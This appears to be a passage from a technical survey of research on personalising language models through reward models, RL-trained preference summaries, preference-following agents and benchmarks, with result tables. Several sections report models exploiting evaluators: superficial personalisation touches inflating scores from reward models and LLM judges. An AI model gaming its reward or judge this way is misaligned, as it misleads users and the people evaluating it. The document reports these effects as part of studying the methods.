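If the restaurant answer scored 3, 4 and −2, its total would be 1.05 + 1.60 − 0.50 = 2.15. A version without the Tesla and the closing note might score 3 on all three, for a total of 3.00. The naturalness score therefore penalises needless displays of personalisation.

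The policy then rewrites its answer using the critique, and the reward model scores the new version. PPO trains on all the original answers and a random half of the rewritten ones. The policy might be much less likely to produce a rewritten answer without the critique in its prompt. The update therefore weights each rewritten answer by the ratio of its probability under the current policy without the critique to its probability when the critique was present, and keeps this ratio within fixed limits. Training on a random half of the rewrites worked better than training on the highest-scoring half (64.1% against 57.0% on the main measure). The researchers think that weak rewrites are useful as examples of what to avoid.

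The table gives win rates (%) against GPT-4o, adjusted for answer length, on 300 questions with user profiles. The models in the first row had the profile in their prompts and no further training.

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 34.0 |
| Supervised | 38.5 | 43.5 |
| DPO | 37.6 | 42.3 |
| PPO, Bradley–Terry reward | 53.1 | 61.6 |
| Critique-Post-Edit | 64.1 | 76.8 |

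The smaller model gained 33 points over the prompted baseline, and the larger gained 43. GPT-4.1 won 62.5% when prompted with the same profiles, so a 14B model scored higher after training than a much stronger commercial one. The results also favour reinforcement learning far more clearly than those of Jang and colleagues, since DPO did no better than supervised training and PPO scored about 15 points or more above both.

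In a separate test with the 7B model, replacing the ordinary reward model with the one that writes critiques raised the win rate from 51.8% to 59.5% and cut the average answer from 995 tokens to 409. Also training on the rewritten answers raised the win rate to 64.1%. The better reward model therefore improved the win rate somewhat more than the rewritten answers did, and it was the main reason the answers had less padding.

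These win rates come from a language-model judge, and Zhu and colleagues noticed that superficial touches could inflate ratings from both the judge and the reward model. If that happened here, ordinary PPO's 53.1% is probably too high. They also found that GPT-4.1's judgements agreed with those of three human experts about as closely as the experts agreed with each other (0.71 against 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). This makes the ranking of the methods more credible, but it doesn't show that a person described in one of the profiles would make the same choices.

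### Agents that follow preferences

An agent takes many steps to complete a task, so users may have preferences about how it works as well as the result. For example, one user may want the agent to ask all its questions at the start, while another may not want any questions. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 such interaction preferences, trained on 12 and kept 8 for testing. GPT-5-Nano simulated the users, who began with vague requests and could supply the missing details when asked.

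The reward for a whole task is the sum of three parts. The first depends on whether the agent completed the task. The second gives a small bonus if the user could answer all the agent's questions easily, and subtracts 0.1 or 0.5 for each question that wasted the user's effort. The third adds 0.05 if the agent fully followed the user's stated preference and otherwise subtracts a penalty. Fixed rules check six of the preferences, such as a limit on the number of questions, and a language model judges the other fourteen. GRPO trains the agent on groups of eight attempts at each task.

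Sun and colleagues started from Seed-OSS-36B, an open model with 36 billion parameters, and tested different combinations of the three rewards. One set of tasks involved finding which functions in a program needed changing, and the other researching in a large collection of web pages. The table shows task scores and the percentage of attempts that followed the user's preference, counting only attempts in which the agent asked at least one question.

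| Rewards used in training | Code, task | Code, preference | Research, task | Research, preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompted model) | 38.6 | 69.1 | 18.2 | 64.8 |
| Task only | 56.8 | 57.4 | 25.5 | 48.2 |
| Task and questions | 55.5 | 47.3 | 26.6 | 55.5 |
| Task and preference | 53.4 | 94.2 | 23.0 | 77.2 |
| All three | 56.3 | 89.3 | 26.6 | 76.9 |

Training on the task alone made the agent 12 points worse at following preferences in the coding tasks and 16.6 points worse in the research tasks. This is the effect described earlier with invented figures, in which a reward that doesn't depend on the prompt teaches the policy to neglect it. With all three rewards, including the one for following preferences, the agent was 20 points better than the prompted model at following preferences in coding and 12 points better in research, and its task scores were about as good as those from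 training on the task alone.

A larger prompted model didn't reliably do better. GPT-5 followed the preferences in 71.4% of its research attempts but only 13.0% of its coding attempts. A developer who trains an agent heavily on completing tasks may therefore need to train it on preferences too, just to keep it from losing its ability to follow them.

Preferences about the result are harder to reward, because a fixed rule can't check whether a travel plan suits a particular person. *From Correctness to Preference* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains agents for such tasks with a method called PARPO. The agent's input includes a user profile and relevant skills retrieved from a memory of earlier tasks. The agent receives one reward for general quality and another for how well its actions suit the user. Part of the second reward comes from a model trained on users' past choices. This model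 gives more weight to choices of less popular items, which is meant to separate a user's own interests from the influence of popularity.

Scores for personal fit can run on a different scale for each user. Suppose one user's scores usually vary by 0.1 and another's by 1.0. An improvement of 0.2 is large for the first user and trivial for the second, but an algorithm that pools their scores would treat the two improvements alike. PARPO keeps a running average m and variance v of each user's personal rewards and computes

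personal advantage = (R − b) / √v, where b is the larger of the group's average and m − γ√v

R is the personal reward for one attempt, and γ is a constant. The baseline b follows the average of the current group of attempts, but it can't fall far below what is normal for that user. If both users' scores exceed the baseline by 0.2, dividing by √v turns that improvement into 2.0 for the first user and 0.2 for the second. The algorithm calculates the advantage for general quality separately, as in GRPO, and trains on a weighted sum of the two advantages.

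On ETAPP, a benchmark of personal-assistant tasks, Qwen3 4B scored 0.49 out of 1 with prompting alone, 0.67 after ordinary GRPO and 0.77 with the full system. The 8B model scored 0.47, 0.75 and 0.83. These gains over prompting are large, but only part of them comes from rewarding the agent for suiting the user. The full 4B system's score fell to 0.72 without this personal reward and to 0.70 without the memory. The 4B model's personalisation score, out of 5, was 2.38 with prompting alone, 3.75 with the system minus the personal reward and 4.23 with the full system. About three quarters of the improvement in personalisation remained without the personal reward, possibly because the agent could still use the profile and the memory.

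Another benchmark, built from the data of merchants on a large Chinese shopping site, also gives mixed support for training. The trained 4B model beat a prompted GPT-4o overall, 0.81 to 0.73. But GPT-4o's recommendations matched the merchant's profile better, scoring 3.89 to the trained model's 2.90, so the trained model's lead came from other qualities, such as using authentic data.

In a blind test on 20 ETAPP tasks, 15 human experts gave PARPO's answers the highest average score, with the largest lead on relevance to the user. Four language-model judges also ranked it first. The comparison included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and another trained agent, but not the same Qwen model with only the profile in its prompt.

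## Using reinforcement learning to write the preference prompt

A model that follows its preference text well can still give answers that don't suit the user if the text is wrong or incomplete. The line Mina wrote herself leaves out her dislike of a curt tone, and a model writing the text for her could leave out more. *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with simulated users who each like reading about either cats or dogs. A language model looked at a few of one user's past choices and wrote that the user preferred short, factual information, without mentioning either animal. A model answering from that summary would have to guess which animal to write about.

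Some researchers conclude that the text of the preference prompt is the weak point and train a model to write it. The model can't learn by imitation, because nobody has a collection of correct preference summaries to copy. But a good summary should help a second model predict the user's recorded choices. This can only be tested once the summary is finished, so these methods use reinforcement learning, with the second model's success as the reward.

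### Rewarding a summary for its predictions

Wu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *RLPF*, first tried this on films, books and places rather than chatbot answers. A small model, Gemini Nano-2, reads 50 of a user's past activities, such as films with ratings, and writes a summary. A larger model whose weights stay fixed then sees only the summary and picks which of four items the user chose next. The reward is

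reward = (1 if the pick is right, otherwise 0) + w × min(C, b × (L − length))

The second term favours summaries shorter than a target length L, up to a cap of C, and w sets how much length matters.

Training the summaries improved predictions of the next item by about 13%, averaged over three datasets. The trained summaries also gave predictions about 12% better than the full list of activities did, using 74% less text. When Wu and colleagues gave the summaries to a different model, PaLM-2 S, accuracy on films still rose from 57.8% to 67.4%, so the benefit of training was not limited to one model.

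They also trained another summariser on a language model's ratings of how coherent, accurate and complete each summary was. Summaries from the model rewarded for prediction were on average 22% better for predicting users' next choices. On the book data, though, a language-model judge preferred summaries from the model trained on ratings in about 61% of the comparisons that weren't ties. A summary can evidently read well without helping much with prediction, which is a good reason to reward prediction directly.

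### Training the reader along with the writer

Nam and colleagues brought the idea to chatbot answers with a method called PLUS. A summariser with three billion parameters reads a few of the user's past conversations. A reward model, often much smaller, then takes the summary z as an extra input when it scores two answers. The summariser receives its reward once the summary is complete:

reward = log sigmoid(r(chosen, z) − r(rejected, z))

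This reward is the Bradley–Terry loss with its sign reversed. A vague summary that leaves the cat answer and the dog answer with equal scores gets a reward of −0.69, and the reward rises towards zero as the right answer's score increases relative to the other's.

Training alternates between the two models. PPO first updates the summariser while the reward model's weights stay fixed. The reward model then trains on the same comparisons with the new summaries while the summariser's weights stay fixed, and the cycle repeats. The reward for a given summary therefore changes during training as the reward model learns to use the summaries. Nam and colleagues chose PPO because it copes well with a changing reward.

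The table shows the preference accuracy (%) of a reward model with half a billion parameters, given different information about the user. The pet test used birds and rabbits, although the training data covered only cats and dogs. The UltraFeedback users are simulated, like those in the VPL experiments. Each cares about either one of two qualities, such as honesty, or some of four qualities. PRISM's users are real people.

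| Information about the user | New pets | UltraFeedback, two qualities | UltraFeedback, four qualities | PRISM, known users | PRISM, new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pooled reward model) | 49.5 | 58.1 | 53.5 | 59.8 | 62.9 |
| Past conversations in full | 72.5 | 59.6 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.6 |
| Untrained summary | 85.8 | 59.9 | 56.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| PLUS summary | 93.7 | 69.4 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 59.7 |
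| True or self-stated preference | 100 | 69.1 | 70.6 | 62.6 | 62.3 |

With two qualities, the trained summary was as useful as the true preference, but in a later re-run reported in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, PLUS beat the pooled model by only about two points. With four qualities, the trained summary gave about half the improvement that the true preference gave over having no information about the user. The trained summaries' lead over untrained ones in the pet test could be due to chance, since both figures have margins of error of about ten points.

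Training both the summariser and the reward model seems necessary. When Nam and colleagues trained only the summariser, using a reward model that had not been trained on summaries, accuracy on the UltraFeedback tests was between 42% and 54%. When they trained only a reward model, on summaries by GPT-4o, accuracy was 59.3% with two qualities and 60.8% with four. The full method, with a reward model of the same size, reached 69.9% and 62.5%. Using a stronger model to write the summaries therefore made up for most of the missing summariser training in the four-quality test, but almost none of it in the two-quality test.

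PLUS also needs less data from each user than VPL does. It still predicted 68.3% of choices in the two-quality test when it was given past conversations without any rejected answers. So Mina could use such a system without ever comparing two answers, as long as other people had supplied the comparisons for training.

The results for real people are much weaker. For PRISM users whose other conversations were in the training data, PLUS had the highest accuracy, but only by about three points over the pooled model. For 308 users who were not in the training data, PLUS did worse than both the pooled model and the untrained summaries. Even the users' own ratings of what mattered to them didn't help the reward model predict new users' choices. Nam and colleagues attribute this to PRISM being small relative to the variety of people in it.

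### The 72% win rate over default GPT-4o

The best-known result for PLUS comes from the same new users. GPT-4o answered two new prompts from each user, both with and without the user's PLUS summary. (An appendix gives a total of 906 prompts, which would be about three per user.) Answers written with the summary beat those written without it 72% to 28% for GPT-4o and 69% to 31% for GPT-4.1.

Nam and colleagues didn't include untrained summaries in this test, so it shows the effect of having a summary but not the effect of training the summariser. Their closest check of the latter is the reward-model test on new PRISM users, in which the untrained summaries scored slightly higher than the trained ones (62.3% vs 59.7%).

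The judge is another weakness. It is a reward model that takes users' survey ratings of qualities such as safety and factuality as input, although the project page, *Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS)*, calls it an "oracle". It correctly predicted 62.3% of new users' choices, slightly fewer than the pooled model. It may also have scored some of the winning answers highly for the wrong reasons. One included the phrase "Given the importance you place on safety and constructive advice", which resembles the showy personalisation that Zhu and colleagues' reward model overrated.

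Many of the summaries would also suit almost anyone. One summary described the user as preferring "detailed, balanced responses", and GPT-4o's answer to whether Jesus is the Son of God then covered Jewish and Muslim views as well as Christian ones. Many other users might have preferred that answer. Testing each user with someone else's summary would have shown how much of the 72% came from personalisation.

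Nam and colleagues ran a better test, using choices that people had actually made. They asked GPT-4o which of two answers a PRISM user had preferred. The summary raised its accuracy from 65.9% to 72.1% for new users, who were not in the training data, and from 52.2% to 73.0% for known users discussing controversial subjects. GPT-4.1 was more accurate than GPT-4o without the summary. Adding it raised accuracy by about three points for known users but made no difference for new users, for whom GPT-4.1 scored 74.35% either way.

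### POPI's objective

POPI does without a separate reward model. Chen and colleagues judge a summary directly by its effect on the model that will write the answers, using a version of the DPO loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(β × [log(π(chosen | x, z) / π₀(chosen | x)) − log(π(rejected | x, z) / π₀(rejected | x))])

Here x is the question, z is the summary, π is the answering model, and π₀ is a copy of π from before training. Only π receives the summary.

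In the first stage, the answering model's weights stay fixed, so π and π₀ differ only in whether they have the summary. The expression in square brackets measures how much more the summary raises the log-probability of the chosen answer than that of the rejected one. If the summary raises the chosen answer's log-probability by 12 and the rejected answer's by 2, with β at 0.1, the margin is 1 and the loss is 0.31. A summary that raised both by the same amount would leave the loss at 0.69. GRPO trains the summariser on groups of eight summaries per user, and a small KL penalty keeps the summariser close to its original writing style.

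In the optional second stage, the summariser's weights stay fixed and the answering model trains on the same loss, with the finished summaries in its prompt. This stage does not need reinforcement learning because the loss is differentiable with respect to the answering model's weights.

Chen and colleagues show that the average loss is the sum of three terms:

average loss = KL(P ‖ P_π) + H(choice | x) − I(choice; z | x)

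P is the true probability of each choice given the question and the summary, and P_π is the probability that the answering model implies. The first term is the generator error, which is zero when the two probabilities match. H is the entropy of the choice, or how uncertain the choice is given only the question, and neither model can change it. I is the mutual information, or how much of that uncertainty the summary removes. Chen and colleagues call it the summary's informativeness.

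Suppose half of all users share Mina's taste for short answers and half share Tom's for long ones, and everyone goes against their own taste 5% of the time. Without a summary, either answer is equally likely to be preferred, so H is 0.693. A summary that always names the right taste leaves an uncertainty of 0.199 from those 5% lapses, so its informativeness is 0.495. If the answering model then gives the preferred answer a probability of 80% instead of 95%, the generator error is 0.094. The total is 0.094 + 0.693 − 0.495, or about 0.29. Training the answering model could remove the 0.094, leaving the 0.199 that can't be removed.

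The two training stages don't correspond exactly to the two terms. The summariser also affects the generator error, so of two equally informative summaries, the first stage favours the one that the fixed answering model uses better. Neither term requires a summary to describe the user truthfully, only to shift the probabilities in the right direction.

### Trained summaries against trained answering models

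Chen and colleagues ran the fullest comparison so far of prompting, trained summaries and trained answering models. Both of POPI's models were copies of Llama 3.2 3B, and each user supplied only four or eight comparisons. The ELIX users want explanations at one of five levels, from an elementary school child to an expert. The Review users have preferences about how positive and how concise a review should be. The Roleplay users are invented people with long, detailed descriptions. GPT-4o judged which of two answers suited each user better by reading the user's true description, which the other models were not given.

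The table gives win rates (%) over the original Llama model given no information about the user. Most of the margins of error are between 4 and 5.5 points.

| Information about the user | Answering model trained? | ELIX | Review | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past comparisons in full | No | 49.31 | 53.46 | 35.26 |
| Untrained summary | No | 47.40 | 57.65 | 39.39 |
| Trained summary | No | 63.84 | 80.99 | 55.36 |
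| Past comparisons in full | Yes | 56.14 | 89.54 | 38.66 |
| Untrained summary | Yes | 40.41 | 65.24 | 53.45 |
| User embedding (LoRe) | Yes | 51.03 | 67.76 | 65.29 |
| Trained summary | Yes | 63.97 | 88.08 | 70.12 |

On ELIX, only the trained summary improved the model's score, raising it to 63.84%. The model did no better with the past comparisons or an untrained summary than with neither. For a user who was a child, the untrained summariser wrote that the preferred answers used "formal and structured language", whereas the trained one listed simple definitions, basic examples and an informal tone.

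The trained summaries were also shorter, at about 53 tokens compared with 536, although the loss does not penalise length. To check whether brevity alone explained the gain, Chen and colleagues told the untrained summariser to write short summaries in the same format. The win rate stayed at 47.5%, so the gain came from the content of the trained summaries.

Training the answering model as well raised preference accuracy from 71.5% to 80.1% but added almost nothing to the ELIX win rate. The model became better at ranking existing answers, but GPT-4o judged the new answers it wrote to be hardly any better.

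GPT-4o judged how well an answer suited the user, not whether it was correct. In one sample answer, written for a preteen from a trained summary, the model wrongly explains that a thermostat turns on the heating when a room is too hot. The summary listed informal language and simple definitions, and added that preferred answers "may lack technical jargon or technical accuracy".

On Review, both kinds of training helped, but the trained summary was no longer essential. An answering model trained with the full comparisons in its prompt did as well as the complete POPI system. The summary still made the prompt much shorter, taking up about 320 tokens per question where the comparisons took up about 3,000.

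On Roleplay, the trained summary did only about five points better than no information, roughly the margin of error. One user was a 50-year-old Romanian civil engineer who cared about sustainability and liked comprehensive, detailed information. The trained summariser instead described a chatbot's abilities: "I can answer questions and provide information on a wide range of topics". Chen and colleagues explain that eight comparisons on scattered topics revealed little about such a user, so the KL penalty pulled the summariser back towards its original behaviour.

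Training the answering model then raised the Roleplay win rate by another 15 points. If the summaries contain so little about the users, much of that gain may come from answers that suit everyone better. An answering model trained on the same comparisons with no information about the user would have shown how much of it does, but the evaluation doesn't include one.

The comparison also omits the original model with the true description in its prompt, which is the most serious gap for anyone choosing between training and prompting. On ELIX, that description is a single sentence, such as "The user is a child in elementary school." If prompting with this sentence won 64% of comparisons, the trained summary would have recovered all the benefit of the true description. If it won 90%, a user who typed the sentence would get far better results than either stage of training provides. Each method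 also had only one training run, so the margins of error account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between runs. All the win rates depend on GPT-4o's judgement of what suits each user.

AlignX, a large collection of forum discussions, records which reply each user preferred, so it can be used to test POPI without GPT-4o. When the system had users' demographic details, POPI's trained summaries gave a preference accuracy of 60.4%, compared with 50% for a model without user information. When it had only users' past comparisons, accuracy was 50.2%, so turning those choices into text gave almost no benefit.

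Once the answering model was trained too, the full information beat the summary in all four AlignX tests, by two to three and a half points. Chen and colleagues suspect that the first stage discards details that an untrained answering model can't use but a trained one could. Alternating between the two stages, as PLUS does, might have kept those details. When Chen and colleagues tried this on ELIX with a smaller model, the summaries grew from 223 tokens to 2,048. With the original answering model, the win rate of these summaries fell from 52.5% to 17.0%. Even with the answering model trained alongside them, the longer summaries did no better than ordinary POPI summaries.

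The same kind of joint training that helped PLUS made POPI's summaries worse, probably because PLUS's reward model had to learn how to use a summary at all, while POPI's answering model could already follow instructions. POPI's answering model therefore had less to gain from joint training, and the summariser no longer had to write text that other models could use.

### Moving a summary to another model

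Chen and colleagues gave POPI's summaries to eight models not used in the training, to test whether a user could keep her summary when she changes chatbots. The table shows ELIX win rates (%) over each model's own answers without user information. Most figures have margins of six or seven points.

| Answering model | Past comparisons in full | Untrained summary | Trained summary |
|---|---|---|---|
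| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.2 | 18.8 | 62.7 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 56.1 | 48.6 | 63.5 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 59.0 | 48.3 | 59.6 |
| Mistral Small | 67.3 | 61.1 | 81.2 |
| Mistral Large | 72.2 | 67.2 | 81.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.4 | 67.9 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.4 | 60.0 | 70.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.4 | 74.5 | 70.9 |
| Average | 63.1 | 55.8 | 70.8 |

The trained summary had the best average win rate and never fell below 59%. Win rates with the full comparisons ranged from 27% to 79%, depending mostly on how capable the model was. The smallest Llama did far worse with the full comparisons than with no information. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, did better with the comparisons than with the trained summary, and Claude Sonnet 4 did about equally well with either. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones are probably even better at working out a preference from four examples.

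Summaries may still be needed for histories much longer than four comparisons. In the PersonaMem-v3 tests, GPT-5.5 gave better personalised answers from a short text memory than from a full history of nearly 300,000 tokens. It is unclear whether a strong model needs special training to write such a memory.

Chen and colleagues also had an untrained Llama with 90 billion parameters write the ELIX summaries. The average win rate was 64.0%, compared with 55.8% for the untrained 3B summariser and 70.8% for the trained one. Training the small model therefore raised the win rate more than replacing it with one 30 times larger. However, the trained model's advantage over the 90B model came from the weaker answering models and from Mistral and GPT-4o mini. With Claude Sonnet 4, the two models' summaries were about equally good, and with DeepSeek-R1, the 90B model's were slightly better.

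A summary written once for all questions may also be too general for a strong model. In a variant of POPI, the summariser sees the new question before it writes. This raised DeepSeek-R1's win rate from 70.9% to 82.0%, although the average over the eight models rose by only about a point. Such a summary could include Mina's wish for full detail about her medication only when she asks about it. But the system has to write a new one for every question, so she no longer has a single text she can check and take elsewhere.

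Results differed again on the other two datasets. On Review, the trained summary beat both alternatives with all eight models and averaged 79.9%, compared with 62.9% for the full comparisons. On Roleplay it averaged 52.6%, and the untrained summary did better for three models. Claude Sonnet 4 won only 37.6% of the time with the trained summary and 14.0% with the full comparisons, so both kinds of information about these users made its answers worse. A developer who moves summaries to a new model therefore has to check that they still help. Chen and colleagues also warn that a readable summary reveals the user's preferences to whichever company runs the model, though the user can edit it first.

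### Summaries that have to last

POPI assumes that preferences stay the same, so it writes a summary once. If Mina's tastes change between January and June, the system needs to revise the text, and some summaries are easier to revise than others. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, build this into the reward for their summariser, AlignXplore+. The basic reward r is the probability that another language model, reading the summary, gives to the user's actual choice. An early summary also earns credit for the updates that follow from it:

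R(early summary) = r(early summary) + γ × average of r(updated summaries)

During training, the summariser writes several early summaries from the first part of a user's history. It then picks one at random and writes several updates to it using the next part of the history. The second term scores these updates, and γ sets its weight. A summary that fits the January choices perfectly but drops everything else would score well on the first term and badly on the second. Without the second term, accuracy on AlignX fell from 73.7% to 71.0% when the summariser updated its summary in steps, and from 75.0% to 73.7% when it saw the whole history at once.

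AlignXplore+ starts from Qwen3 8B, a newer and stronger model than POPI's. Liu and colleagues first trained it on 540,000 synthetic examples, keeping only summaries that led a model to the user's real choice, and then applied reinforcement learning. This second step raised accuracy from 65.0% to 75.0% on AlignX, which was part of the training data, but added only about two points on answer-choice tests that were unlike the training data.

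The comparison with the untrained Qwen model is similar. AlignXplore+ gained 12 points on AlignX, but on six benchmarks outside its training data the change ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 3.7. One of the losses was on style preferences from the *Personalized Soups* data, where the untrained model already scored 87.5%, so a capable model apparently needs no special training to recognise style preferences such as a liking for friendly answers.

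Liu and colleagues also tried the summaries with two other answering models. On AlignX, AlignXplore+ wrote more useful summaries than DeepSeek-R1, which is more than 80 times larger and had no special training for the task. On unfamiliar choices between answers, DeepSeek-R1's summaries were more useful. GPT-OSS-20B made the right choice 78.7% of the time with them and 75.7% of the time with those from AlignXplore+.

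## Whether models use the preferences they are given

A reward model can have Mina's entire history in its input and still score answers much as it would for anyone else. Its accuracy doesn't always reveal this. Her history contains old questions and answers as well as her choices between them, and a model may use the text of the questions and answers to improve its predictions while ignoring which answers she liked.

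### Reversing a user's choices

*Using Context Is Not Enough* separates the two with a reversal test. The researchers trained small reward models to read four of a simulated user's past comparisons, with the answers labelled "chosen" and "rejected", before scoring two new answers. They then swapped the labels in some of the comparisons and left the text unchanged. If Mina's history shows her choosing short answers, the edited history describes someone with Tom's taste.

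The flip rate is the share of initially correct predictions that change after the swap. The researchers kept a swap only if every simulated user who fitted the new history would prefer the other answer, so a model that used the labels perfectly would score 100%. The reward models averaged 14.05%.

Some of the initially correct predictions must have been luck. In the test with two kinds of user, one who always chose the more helpful answer and one who always chose the more honest, a reward model built on Qwen2.5 0.5B correctly predicted only 53.3% of new choices. A model that ignored the labels would also be right about half the time, and none of its predictions would flip. The low flip rate and the low accuracy are therefore both signs that the reward model made little use of the labels.

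The history did raise the same model's accuracy in training, from 48.4% to 97.1%. The researchers conclude that the models used the content of the history but not the labels, perhaps through shortcuts such as which questions the user had been asked. Memorisation may be one of these shortcuts. The four comparisons came from a pool of 100, which allows about 3.9 million combinations, so nearly all of the 7,516 training examples had their own combination of old questions. A model could have memorised the right answer for each one without learning anything about preferences.

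Telling the model to pay attention to the labels didn't reliably help. With two kinds of user, an added instruction raised the flip rate from 6.8% to 9.0%. With four kinds, it lowered the rate from 20.8% to 8.2% and reduced accuracy by more than a point.

*APeB* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, seems to give the opposite result. It compares predictions made with no history, with another user's history of the same length and with the user's real history. Across 500 sessions and three models, the other user's history helped little and the real one helped substantially. But replacing a history changes its subject matter as well as the choices, so a model could pass this test by noticing what a person tends to ask about. The reversal test keeps the subject matter fixed. *In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation* gave language models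 different feedback histories to see whether their answers would change to match. It also found that models without special training struggled to infer preferences from past feedback.

### Writing choices into temporary weights

The remedy in *Using Context Is Not Enough* is to stop relying on the model to interpret the labels. Its method, P-TTT, uses test-time training, which means changing some of a model's weights while it is in use. The reward model reads each past comparison and records its internal activations at the last token of each answer. These are two lists of numbers, k⁺ for the chosen answer and k⁻ for the rejected one. The method then changes a weight matrix W in every sixth layer:

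new W = W + η × v × (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

η sets the size of the step, and v is a direction inside the model that the training links to higher rewards. The T turns the list from a column into a row, so that multiplying it by v gives a matrix of the same shape as W. The update strengthens the link between high reward and whatever distinguishes the chosen answer from the rejected one. The model then no longer needs the history in its input, and scores new answers with the changed weights, which apply only to this user.

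Suppose, for example, that each k has only two numbers, the first high for short answers and the second high for chatty ones. W is then a single row of two numbers, and v can be 1. Mina chooses an answer with k⁺ = (0.9, 0.3) over one with k⁻ = (0.1, 0.5). The difference is (0.8, −0.2), so with η at 0.5 the update adds (0.4, −0.1) to W. A new short answer with activations (1.0, 0.5) gains 0.4 × 1.0 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35 points, and a new long one with (0.2, 0.5) gains 0.03, so the short answer rises 0.32 points relative to the long one.

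If the shared weights had put the long answer one point ahead, it would still lead after this single choice. Four such choices raise the short answer by 1.28 points, putting it 0.28 ahead. Reversing all four labels reverses the adjustment, so the long answer then leads by 2.28.

P-TTT's flip rate averaged 77.81%. Much of this follows from the design, because reversing every label reverses the adjustment, and the prediction flips whenever the adjustment is larger than the original gap between the scores. A high flip rate therefore shows that the user's choices have a large effect, but only accuracy can show whether that effect is correct.

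The next table gives preference accuracy (%) on new comparisons. Results for Qwen2.5 0.5B are before the slash and those for Llama 3.2 1B are after it. The users in the last column come from the PersonalLLM dataset, and each ranks answers by their own weighted sum of scores from ten existing reward models.

| Method | Two kinds of user | Four kinds of user | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 49.9 / 49.9 | 58.4 / 58.5 | 48.8 / 50.0 |
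| Past comparisons in the input | 53.3 / 51.9 | 60.5 / 60.1 | 51.1 / 56.0 |
| PLUS summary | 51.8 / 51.4 | 58.9 / 58.7 | 50.7 / 50.8 |
| VPL embedding | 50.2 / 50.2 | 57.7 / 58.6 | 50.1 / 50.0 |
| VPL with Kim and Kim's fix | 52.7 / 50.6 | 58.8 / 59.2 | 50.2 / 50.1 |
| Shared starting point, adapted to each user | 69.6 / 70.7 | 59.4 / 62.3 | 58.2 / 57.4 |
| P-TTT | 75.4 / 74.5 | 64.0 / 64.6 | 61.3 / 62.5 |

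The two methods that adjust weights for each user did best in nearly every column. The method in the second-last row, from *One Adapts to Any*, has to run a small training procedure for each user, while P-TTT needs only the simple addition above. P-TTT also scored answers 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as a model with the comparisons in its input. Replacing P-TTT's update with one designed for predicting text reduced Qwen's accuracy with two kinds of user from 75.4% to 50.1%.

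But as with user embeddings, Mina can't read or edit temporary weights. The experiments also gave P-TTT only choices, so they don't show whether it would work well alongside a written preference.

### Why PLUS and VPL scored so low

With two kinds of user, PLUS reached 69.4% in its own paper and VPL reached 76.4%, but in the re-run both scored close to 50%. The size of the reward model may explain part of VPL's drop, since VPL's own test used a model with seven billion parameters. It can't explain PLUS's drop, because Nam and colleagues used the same Qwen model as the re-run. But their summariser had three billion parameters, and if the re-run used a weaker one, that would have lowered the score.

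The data probably differ too. The pooled reward model scored 58.1% in Nam and colleagues' test with two kinds of user and 49.9% in the re-run. With four kinds, it scored 53.5% in their test and 58.4% in the re-run. Both teams built their users from UltraFeedback, but differences this large in the simplest baseline suggest that they didn't select or balance the comparisons in the same way.

Poor tuning is a third possible cause. The researchers ran the other methods' published code and followed the original advice on settings, but people usually put more effort into tuning their own method. PLUS trains two models in alternation against a changing reward, so its training can fail in many ways. Chance is a less likely cause, since PLUS's three runs on the two-user data differed by only about a tenth of a point. VPL's failure is less surprising than PLUS's, because Kim and Kim had already found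 that its embeddings often contain almost no information about the user.

The low scores therefore suggest that these methods are fragile, and that a developer can't count on a published gain carrying over to a new dataset. They are only weak evidence that the methods can't work.

### Personalized RewardBench

The simulated users in these tests differ in one or two broad qualities. *Personalized RewardBench* instead starts from 2,830 questions that people posted online about arts, lifestyle and society. Each question has a rubric listing the points the person wanted the answer to address, which a language model extracted from the person's longer explanation. The user profile is up to ten of the person's earlier posts, chosen for relevance to the question.

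Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one that addressed the rubric (the chosen answer) and one that deliberately avoided it (the rejected answer). Human annotators rated how well each answer met the rubric on a scale from 1 to 5. The chosen answers averaged about 4.9 and the rejected ones about 1.5. The two were meant to be equally good in other respects, but the annotators rated the rejected answers somewhat less helpful, at 4.3 to 4.6 compared with 4.9 or more for the chosen ones.

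Reward models could therefore do fairly well without knowing anything about the user. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. In one example, the rubric includes communicating with a supervisor. The chosen answer recommends talking to the supervisor, while the rejected one gives technical advice. Many people would prefer the chosen answer. Even a simple classifier given only the frequency of common function words in each answer was right 61% to 65% of the time, so a score in the low sixties is weak evidence of personalisation.

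When Gemini received the true rubric, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. This was an easy version of the task because Gemini had written the answers from those same rubrics, but the result still suggests that a strong model can accurately apply a preference once it is put into words. Specialised reward models do worse. *RMGAP* (2026) tests 24 of them with prompts written to call for one particular answer over others. The best model ranked 70% of pairs correctly, but picked the best answer from the whole set only 49% of the time.

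The reward models were less accurate when given a user's raw profile than when given no information about the user. They were trained to score an answer to a question, and the profile's old posts about other matters were unlike anything in that training. The researchers then trained a separate model, the planner, to predict a rubric from the profile and the new question. When given this rubric instead of the raw profile, the reward models recovered the lost accuracy and often did better than with no user information. The planner was trained on about 24,000 questions with known rubrics, which a developer would rarely have.

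Training the reward models to use a description of the user gave mixed results. Across five methods and three subjects, adding the description improved accuracy in 12 of 15 cases with Llama 3.1 8B, but in only five with Llama 3.2 3B. For an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, it raised the 8B model's average accuracy from 59.2% to 61.1% and lowered the 3B model's from 70.4% to 68.5%. The Bradley–Terry controls also received some information about the user, so this comparison may understate the description's benefit.

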